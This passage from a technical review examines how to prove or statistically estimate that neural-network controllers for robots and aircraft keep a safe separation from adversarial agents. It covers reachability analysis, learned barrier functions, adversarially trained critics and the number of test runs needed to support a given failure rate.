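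Dong and colleagues define two kinds of set. In the backprojection set, both agents follow their networks, as in the first two rows. In the backreachable set, both agents can use any permitted command, as in the last row. Because the backreachable set ignores the robot's network, using it would classify even a perfect policy as unsafe. A proof against an adversary needs a set between these two, where the robot follows its network and the other agent can use any permitted command.

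To compute that set, the optimization program drops the constraints that describe the other agent's network and lets that agent command any velocity within the speed limit. This leaves fewer on-off variables, so the problem may be easier to solve. But removing constraints can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged, so each side of the polygon stays where it is or moves outward. If the resulting polygon still lies inside the collision set, the same induction proves separation at the end of each step from any adversary that obeys the speed limit.

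With inertia, the rule has to start from a larger forbidden set, which also includes the states from which a breach is already inevitable.

Free choices also enlarge the unsafe region in an aircraft example from a yearly comparison of closed-loop tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft whose network issues advice every second while the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate within the advised range. The intruder flies level. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools prove that it stays clear for the ten steps tested if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but both find a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the two aircraft closer together.

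### Cells and probabilities

Another way to handle complicated shapes is to divide the state space into small cells. For each cell, a network verifier lists every action the network could choose from a state in that cell. The program then works out which cells the system could enter next. With enough cells, the set of reachable cells can approximate any shape, so the routes to the left and right of a post stay separate.

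*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) uses cells to bound the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. (This is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) The networks are loosely based on ACAS X. In the model, the intruder accelerates upward, accelerates downward or holds its vertical speed each second, with a probability of one third for each. When the network has issued an alert, the controlled aircraft accelerates against the advice 20 per cent of the time.

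For a cell c, the bound is

P(c) = max over possible actions of Σ pᵢ · (largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. Collision cells have P = 1. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle. Both maximizations err on the side of danger, so the true probability under the model cannot exceed P.

Large cells can make this bound useless. In a simplified version with a fixed intruder descent rate, 340,000 cells gave a trivial upper bound of 1. Splitting cells wherever the possible next cells had very different probabilities raised the count to 8.9 million and lowered the bound to 0.0305. Splitting cells further where the network's choice of action mattered gave 12 million cells and a bound of 0.0268.

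For the full problem, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The bound is highest in a cell where both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

A 6 per cent bound is much too high for an aviation safety case, but it is an upper limit for the worst starting cell, and simulations gave lower figures. A bigger problem is that the bound assumes the intruder moves at random. An intruder that picks one of three accelerations every second for 40 seconds has about 12 billion billion possible sequences. If only one sequence leads to a collision, it adds almost nothing to the collision probability, but an adversary could fly that sequence every time. To cover an adversary, the program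 would have to replace the average over the intruder's choices with the worst choice.

Katz and colleagues chose a probabilistic analysis partly because a yes-or-no analysis would probably turn up some sequence of accelerations that causes a collision, and the system would then count as unsafe. This is a good reason only when the other aircraft is not trying to collide.

### What no program can decide

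Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that no program can decide, for every ReLU network in every piecewise-linear environment, whether the system will eventually reach a given condition.

Their proof uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited tape. Two real numbers can store the tape's contents, one for each side of the machine's current position, because a real number can have infinitely many digits. A piecewise-linear rule can update those numbers as the machine updates its tape. The system then reaches a certain state if and only if the machine halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide whether every machine halts. If that state counts as a collision, no program can decide in every case whether the robot and the other agent stay separated forever.

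The result holds even for a fully predictable environment, so the adversary's freedom is not the cause. Every tool that verifies systems over unlimited time must sometimes fail to give an answer, but proofs about particular systems are still possible. The induction for the running example is still valid, and a tool can find similar invariants for many other controllers.

The question becomes decidable over a fixed number of steps, though still hard in the worst case. Akintunde and colleagues tested their program on the aircraft problem with three possible pilot accelerations per second, which gives 3ᵏ sequences after k steps. From one starting descent rate, the check took 0.6 seconds for one step and 797 seconds for six, even with eight solvers in parallel. Finding a failure can be much faster. The program took 1.7 seconds to find a case where the aircraft was less than 98 feet from the intruder's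 altitude after three steps, although the network had advised a climb each time. The check does not cover accelerations between the three tested values, which an adversary could also use.

### How large a system the tools can handle

The 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues included four tools and 12 benchmark systems. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the largest systems had 12 state variables. One of these was a drone that had to climb to a set height and stay there, starting from anywhere within 0.4 m of the origin along each axis. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to verify five seconds of flight. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, took almost an hour, and a third tool, JuliaReach, could verify the drone only for a much smaller set of starting positions.

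The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to verify. No tool could verify a four-variable spacecraft docking problem for all the required starting states, because its speed limit is a nonlinear function of position. Frequent control steps also make verification harder, since each one can loosen the enclosure of the reachable states.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combined linear bounds on the network with similar bounds on the motion, and split both wherever that helped most. Its program, CLIPPER, handled discrete-time versions of 10 of the previous year's 12 problem instances, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. On a four-variable vehicle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two earlier programs of a similar type took more than one hour and more than four hours. None of the six tools solved the discrete-time version of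 the drone problem.

A robot and one adversary, both with inertia, would have few enough variables to fit within these limits. But none of the benchmarks contains an agent that is free to pursue the controlled vehicle. In the car-following problem, the front car brakes in a prescribed way, and all four tools prove in less than four seconds of computing that the cars stay a safe distance apart for five seconds. In the aircraft problem, the intruder flies level. One vehicle model includes an arbitrary disturbance, but it changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001.

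CLIPPER's mathematical model allows any disturbance within fixed limits at every step, so an adversary's velocity could be modeled as a disturbance. The adversary in the running example would add as much as 0.3 m of uncertainty in each period. The enclosure of the reachable set will soon be too large to prove anything unless the robot's responses shrink that set again, as they do under the second hand-worked policy.

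### Training networks that are easier to verify

The training method can matter as much as the tool. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass a set of slightly altered inputs through the network during training and penalize the size of the resulting set of commands. The network learns to respond similarly to similar observations, which keeps the enclosure small. They could verify these controllers for input errors up to nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning.

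One benchmark in the 2026 comparison tests this kind of training on a simulated robot that must avoid a square obstacle for six seconds and then be in a goal area. It uses two networks of the same size that differ only in how they were trained.

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
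| immrax | No result reported | 33 s |

CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the one trained with set-based training. The obstacle stands still, so the result does not show that set-based training would help as much against a pursuer. It is still easy to try before switching to a more powerful verifier.

All these networks receive a few exact quantities such as position and speed. Networks that take raw sensor data are much harder to verify. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tried to verify a small racing car that steered through a hallway using laser distance readings. The best tool they could use could handle about 40 laser rays, but the car's sensor had 1,081. In real runs with reflective surfaces covered, the controllers drove safely only about 90 per cent of the time, because the laser still sometimes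 returned wrong distances that the verified model did not include.

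## Learned safety certificates and statistical guarantees

Exact methods run out of memory or time as the number of state variables grows, and legged robots have many. The controller in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trained for a four-legged robot facing an opponent, reads 62 numbers at every step. For systems of this size, engineers train a network to approximate either a control barrier function or the safety value V, which is the smallest margin the robot can guarantee from a given state. A safety filter can then use the network in place of an exact solution, but the network is only a candidate certificate until someone checks it.

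### Training the robot against an opponent

Oh and colleagues train three networks together in a simulator. The controller chooses the robot's command u. The opponent sees u and then chooses its own move w. The critic estimates Q(x, u, w), the smallest margin from state x onward if the two sides make these moves now and play well afterward. Training repeats three steps:

1. The simulator carries out both moves and returns the next state x′ and its margin g(x′).
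2. The program shifts the critic's estimate toward (1 − γ) g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), Q(x′, u′, w′) }. Here u′ and w′ are the moves the two networks would make next, and γ is a constant below 1.
3. The program adjusts the controller to raise the critic's estimate and the opponent to lower it.

The second step makes the same kind of update as the recursion that filled in the table for the dead-end corridor. A grid solver makes this update for every cell, whereas training makes it only for states that come up in simulation. Adding variables therefore no longer multiplies the memory required, but the critic's estimates may be badly wrong for states that rarely came up.

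The opponent learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to its best response to that controller. But this response is suited to only one controller, and a filter will issue different commands. Oh and colleagues therefore train a final opponent against many controllers, saved at various stages of several training runs.

At run time, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's for which Q(x, u, w) is at least a chosen fraction of V(x), where the opponent network supplies w. Oh and colleagues prove that with the exact V and Q, such a command exists in every state of the safe set and keeps the robot there. They acknowledge that this guarantee does not extend to trained approximations.

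Another way to train a barrier is to label sample states as safe or unsafe and fit a network to the labels. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, label a state safe only if at least one emergency manoeuvre still works in simulation, given the limits of the motors and steering. Labels based on distance alone would not account for inertia. In simulated racing on 200 new layouts, their filter reduced unsafe runs from 12 to none. For a robot facing an adversary, a state would have to be labelled safe only if at least one manoeuvre works against every motion the adversary is permitted to make.

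### Why the result is only a candidate

A small error in the critic near the boundary of the safe set can lead the filter to certify an unsafe state. Suppose the robot in the running example has inertia and is driving at 1.0 m/s toward an adversary that approaches head-on. It needs a gap of 1.73 m to brake and back away in time. If the gap is only 1.70 m, it will shrink to 0.97 m, so the true value is −0.03 m. A critic that is 0.05 m too optimistic outputs +0.02 m, and the filter accepts the state even though a breach is inevitable.

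If the error never exceeded 0.05 m, the filter could exclude every unsafe state by requiring an estimate of at least 0.05 m. But training and testing measure only the average error over sampled states, and the largest error could be much bigger.

The trained opponent may also miss the worst attack, because the theory behind this kind of training guarantees only a local solution, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy slightly. For example, an opponent might learn to charge straight at the robot in a closed room. Veering slightly makes the charge less effective, so training keeps this strategy even if a completely different one, such as herding the robot into a corner, would succeed. The critic then overestimates how safe the corner is.

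Oh and colleagues prove a limited kind of robustness. If their opponent network is locally optimal, a command that passes the test against that network also passes against opponents with similar network weights, but a real adversary may behave quite differently from these opponents.

### Tests against forces and live opponents

Oh and colleagues learned a safe set for a pendulum with two state variables, and it was close to the exact set computed on a grid. They then tested a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables while an opponent pushed its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with their filter, in 38 per cent with a filter that intervenes only at the last moment, and in 16 per cent without a filter.

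The filter predicted attacks with the same network that controlled the opponent's pushes. The trials therefore provide little evidence about an adversary that pushes differently, and none of them involved an agent trying to move closer to another.

Wu and colleagues tested moving opponents in a game where two four-legged robots, on a field of 5.2 by 3.0 m, each try to reach the other's end line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team first trains a filter against an adversary, then keeps the filter on both while training the playing policy and afterward. In simulation, the robot avoided all three faults in 90 per cent of these games and in 88 per cent of games in a version with one attacker and one defender.

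On a real field, the robot avoided a human opponent in eight of ten rounds as attacker and nine of ten as defender. The human's peak speed averaged more than 2 m/s. These results are good for close quarters but fall far short of a separation guarantee. The scoring also counts a collision against whichever player is closing in faster, so a robot could have a perfect record even if opponents kept running into it. Wu and colleagues prove their main theorem for perfect filters and describe guarantees for imperfect ones as an open question.

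### Barriers measured in seconds

A barrier can measure time instead of distance. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* defines the adversarial time-to-collision as the shortest time in which another agent could reach the robot if the robot kept its current velocity. The barrier is this time minus a chosen reaction time.

A barrier based only on distance gives the same value to all states with the same gap, even though the robot's velocity affects how soon the adversary can force a collision. In the running example, suppose the gap is 3 m and a gap of 1.0 m counts as a collision. If the robot is driving toward the adversary at 1.0 m/s, the adversary can force a collision in 2/1.6 = 1.25 s. If the robot is standing still, it takes 3.3 s, and if the robot is driving away at 1.0 m/s, the slower adversary never catches it.

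Computing this time exactly requires optimizing over every motion the pursuer could make, which is too slow to do within a control cycle. The paper makes two simplifications to the calculation, each of which weakens the guarantee.

| Version of the barrier | How it obtains the time | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Optimizes over all permitted pursuits | Any adversary within its limits |
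| Pursuit law | Simulates one fixed rule of pursuit | A pursuer that follows this rule |
| Neural surrogate | Uses a network trained on the simulated times | Nothing |

Even the first two guarantees hold only if a suitable command exists at every moment, and the paper does not show that one does for aircraft with limited acceleration.

The simulated aircraft use the last version. According to the paper, the guarantee does not carry over to the network because the network can overestimate or underestimate the time. The average error is less than 1.5 s when the true time is below 30 s. The paper suggests training the network never to overestimate, which would restore the guarantee against the assumed pursuit law. This would still require a proof that the trained network never overestimates.

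In simulations lasting 50,000 seconds, eight aircraft flew between waypoints while up to three pursuers tried to hit them. The table gives collisions per 100 seconds.

| Pursuers | No barrier | Distance-based barrier | Time-based barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Top speed 0.9 times the aircraft's | 5.10 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| Top speed 1.5 times the aircraft's | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 |

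The time-based barrier also let the aircraft reach more waypoints than the distance-based one. But in formation flight with slow pursuers, only the distance-based barrier avoided every collision.

A companion paper by Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, adds random disturbances and derives a lower bound on the probability of avoiding a collision. In its main test, the other agent simply crosses the robot's path at constant velocity. The lower bound was 75 per cent, and 91.8 per cent of 1,000 trials with the time-to-collision barrier were safe. With another barrier that had the same lower bound, only 62.4 per cent were safe. The theorem assumes that the robot can always satisfy the barrier condition, which was sometimes impossible with this second barrier.

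The guarantee also weakens with time. With the settings used in this test, the guaranteed probability after T seconds is 0.9 e^(−0.018 T), which is about 75 per cent after ten seconds and 31 per cent after a minute.

### Proving the barrier condition over a region

A network verifier can turn a candidate into a certificate by proving two things about the learned barrier h:

- h is negative in every state where the gap is below D.
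- In every state near the boundary h = 0, some available command keeps h from falling too fast, whatever the adversary does.

In the running example, the candidate h = d − 0.95 fails the first test at a gap of 0.97 m. The second test is harder because the verifier has to bound the network's slope as well as its output.

Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, tested learned barriers against both conditions after training. The earlier work they review formally verified learned barriers, but each for one fixed environment. Their barrier instead takes as input the robot's state relative to a single obstacle, so one check can cover every map. This works only if the relative measurements contain enough information to predict how they will change. For instance, a small aircraft climbing toward an obstacle can brake only by cutting its thrust, while one descending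 toward it can brake with its engine. Of 65 approaches from below in which braking could have prevented a collision, 16 ended in one when the barrier could not distinguish these two cases, compared with 5 when it could.

For the simplest system, a point robot with limited acceleration, the checked domain covered distances of 0.4 to 4 m from the obstacle, closing speeds up to 3.54 m/s and obstacle radii of 0.6 to 1.5 m. Bhave and Khound randomly sampled small boxes from this domain and used a bounding method from the α,β-CROWN family to test whether the second condition held throughout each box.

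| System | What they checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 1,583 boxes | 99.62% |
| Planar aircraft | 1,431 boxes | 97.20% |
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | Single states near the boundary | 99.98% |
| The same quadrotor, hovering | Single states near the boundary | 99.06% |

For the point robot, only 35.1 per cent of boxes with sides of 0.1 passed. The 99.62 per cent pass rate required sides of 0.00125, and covering the whole domain with boxes that small would take at least hundreds of billions. Bhave and Khound therefore describe their result as a statistical estimate of where the condition holds. When tested at single points, the condition held in 99.956 per cent of cases. The condition itself therefore fails at about one point in 2,300, so no verifier could certify the entire domain. To certify a whole region, a team would have to retrain the barrier or exclude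 the failing states from the region.

The quadrotor flew 576 runs from rest without a collision, but uncertified fallbacks took over in 2 to 13 per cent of steps. Without them, five of the 576 runs ended in a collision. All the obstacles were stationary spheres. Against an adversary, the second condition would also have to hold for the worst velocity the adversary could choose, and a barrier trained around fixed obstacles may well fail it.

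### How many runs without a failure

If no verifier can handle the network, a team can run the complete system many times and calculate what the results support. A policy that fails with probability p per run passes N independent runs with probability (1 − p)^N. To support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, N must be large enough that a policy failing 0.1 per cent of the time would pass at most 1 per cent of the time:

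0.999^N ≤ 0.01, so N ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 = 4,602.9.

The team therefore needs 4,603 runs without a failure. The confidence level describes the test, in which a policy with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or more would pass at most 1 per cent of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 4,605,168 |

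If the plan allows for one failure, ruling out 0.1 per cent takes roughly 6,600 runs. In general, with k failures in N runs, the bound ε on the failure rate must satisfy

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where 1 − β is the confidence level and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. Hu obtains this formula from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores from sample runs into a bound without assuming any particular shape for their distribution. The score here is the smallest margin during a ten-second encounter.

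Hu tests the filter that estimates whether the other agent is a pedestrian or a Segway rider against a trained adversary. Of 20,000 runs, 438 failed, which gives a certified safety rate of at least 97.34 per cent at 99.999 per cent confidence. In 338 of those failures, the robot had also wrongly ruled out what the other agent went on to do. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the robot's estimate could be trusted. In 20,000 runs from starts the classifier trusted, 107 failed, and the certified rate rose to 99.21 per cent. The classifier rejects about 5 per cent of starts, for which the robot needs a more cautious filter or a human driver.

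Statistical testing can also guide training. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, test a policy on random scenarios, add any failures to the training set, retrain and restart the test. When a policy passes, they enlarge the range of starting states and repeat. Their final quadrotor policy had a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence, over a region with 224 times the volume of one certified mathematically for a simple linear controller. Because the region has twelve dimensions, it is on average only 57 per cent wider along each axis. Other policies, whose training had also converged, broke the safety limits in 5 to 48 per cent of runs even in the smaller region.

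Testing one policy after another until one passes lowers the confidence level. If each of twenty bad policies has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 18 per cent. A team that plans for up to twenty attempts can divide the 1 per cent equally among them, which raises the number of runs required per attempt from 4,603 to 7,598.

### Starts and opponents outside the sample

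The bound applies only to the distribution of starting conditions and opponents from which the team sampled its runs. Suppose the policy with the three-unit spike is tested for one control period at a time, from a random starting gap between 1 and 11 m, against an adversary that always charges. The policy fails only when the gap falls within a range about 6 mm wide, where the spike is high enough to cause a breach. The failure rate is therefore 0.06 per cent, and the statement "below 0.1 per cent" is true. But an adversary that knows the network can breach the separation every time by stopping at a gap of 1.505 m, waiting for the next observation and then charging.

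An adversary without a copy of the network can search for weaknesses by trial and error. If each varied attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Since the network's weights are fixed, an attempt that succeeds once will probably work again.

Hu states that the conformal guarantee holds for the encounters produced by one fixed opponent policy and does not cover all permitted opponents. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's corrected commands do not change the distribution of encounters, which may fail if the opponent reacts to the commands.

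### Is a probability enough?

Hu argues that testing against one strong opponent is still useful because it creates especially dangerous encounters, and a less aggressive opponent usually causes no more failures. This argument is reasonable if the other agents are ordinary road users, but it is weaker for adversaries, whose attacks differ in more than aggressiveness. Hu's trained opponent succeeded partly by moving ambiguously, and Oh and colleagues needed an additional opponent because the first had learned to attack only one controller.

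Supporters can also point out that exact methods may not be an option. Hu's system has 18 variables, and grid methods are impractical beyond about seven. Curcio and colleagues note that formal verification depends on the network's architecture and the system's complexity, while simulation-based tests are more flexible. They add that the conclusions of these tests depend heavily on how well the samples cover the operating conditions.

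For a wheeled robot, guaranteeing separation with a filter that can override the learned system is usually better than certifying the whole system. The filter is proved to maintain separation under a simple model of the robot's motion. This proof is not enough for a legged robot, which may fall over while carrying out the retreat that the filter commands.

For encounters with ordinary pedestrians, a statistical guarantee is adequate if the failure rate is acceptable. At 0.1 per cent per encounter and 50 encounters a day, a robot would violate the minimum separation about once every 20 days. That may be tolerable for a light, slow robot but not for a heavy one. Critics of statistical guarantees have the stronger case when someone is deliberately looking for a weakness, because that person controls how often the rare failure occurs.

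Proof and statistics can be combined if the proof covers the adversary's choices and the statistics cover the robot's own hardware. For example, a team could measure how far a legged robot strays from its commanded motion and add that distance to D in the proof. However, a low failure rate per control period can still mean frequent failures. A robot that exceeds the measured limit in 0.1 per cent of control periods, at two periods per second, does so about once every eight minutes. The tests should therefore measure the failure rate per encounter, or support a much lower rate per period.
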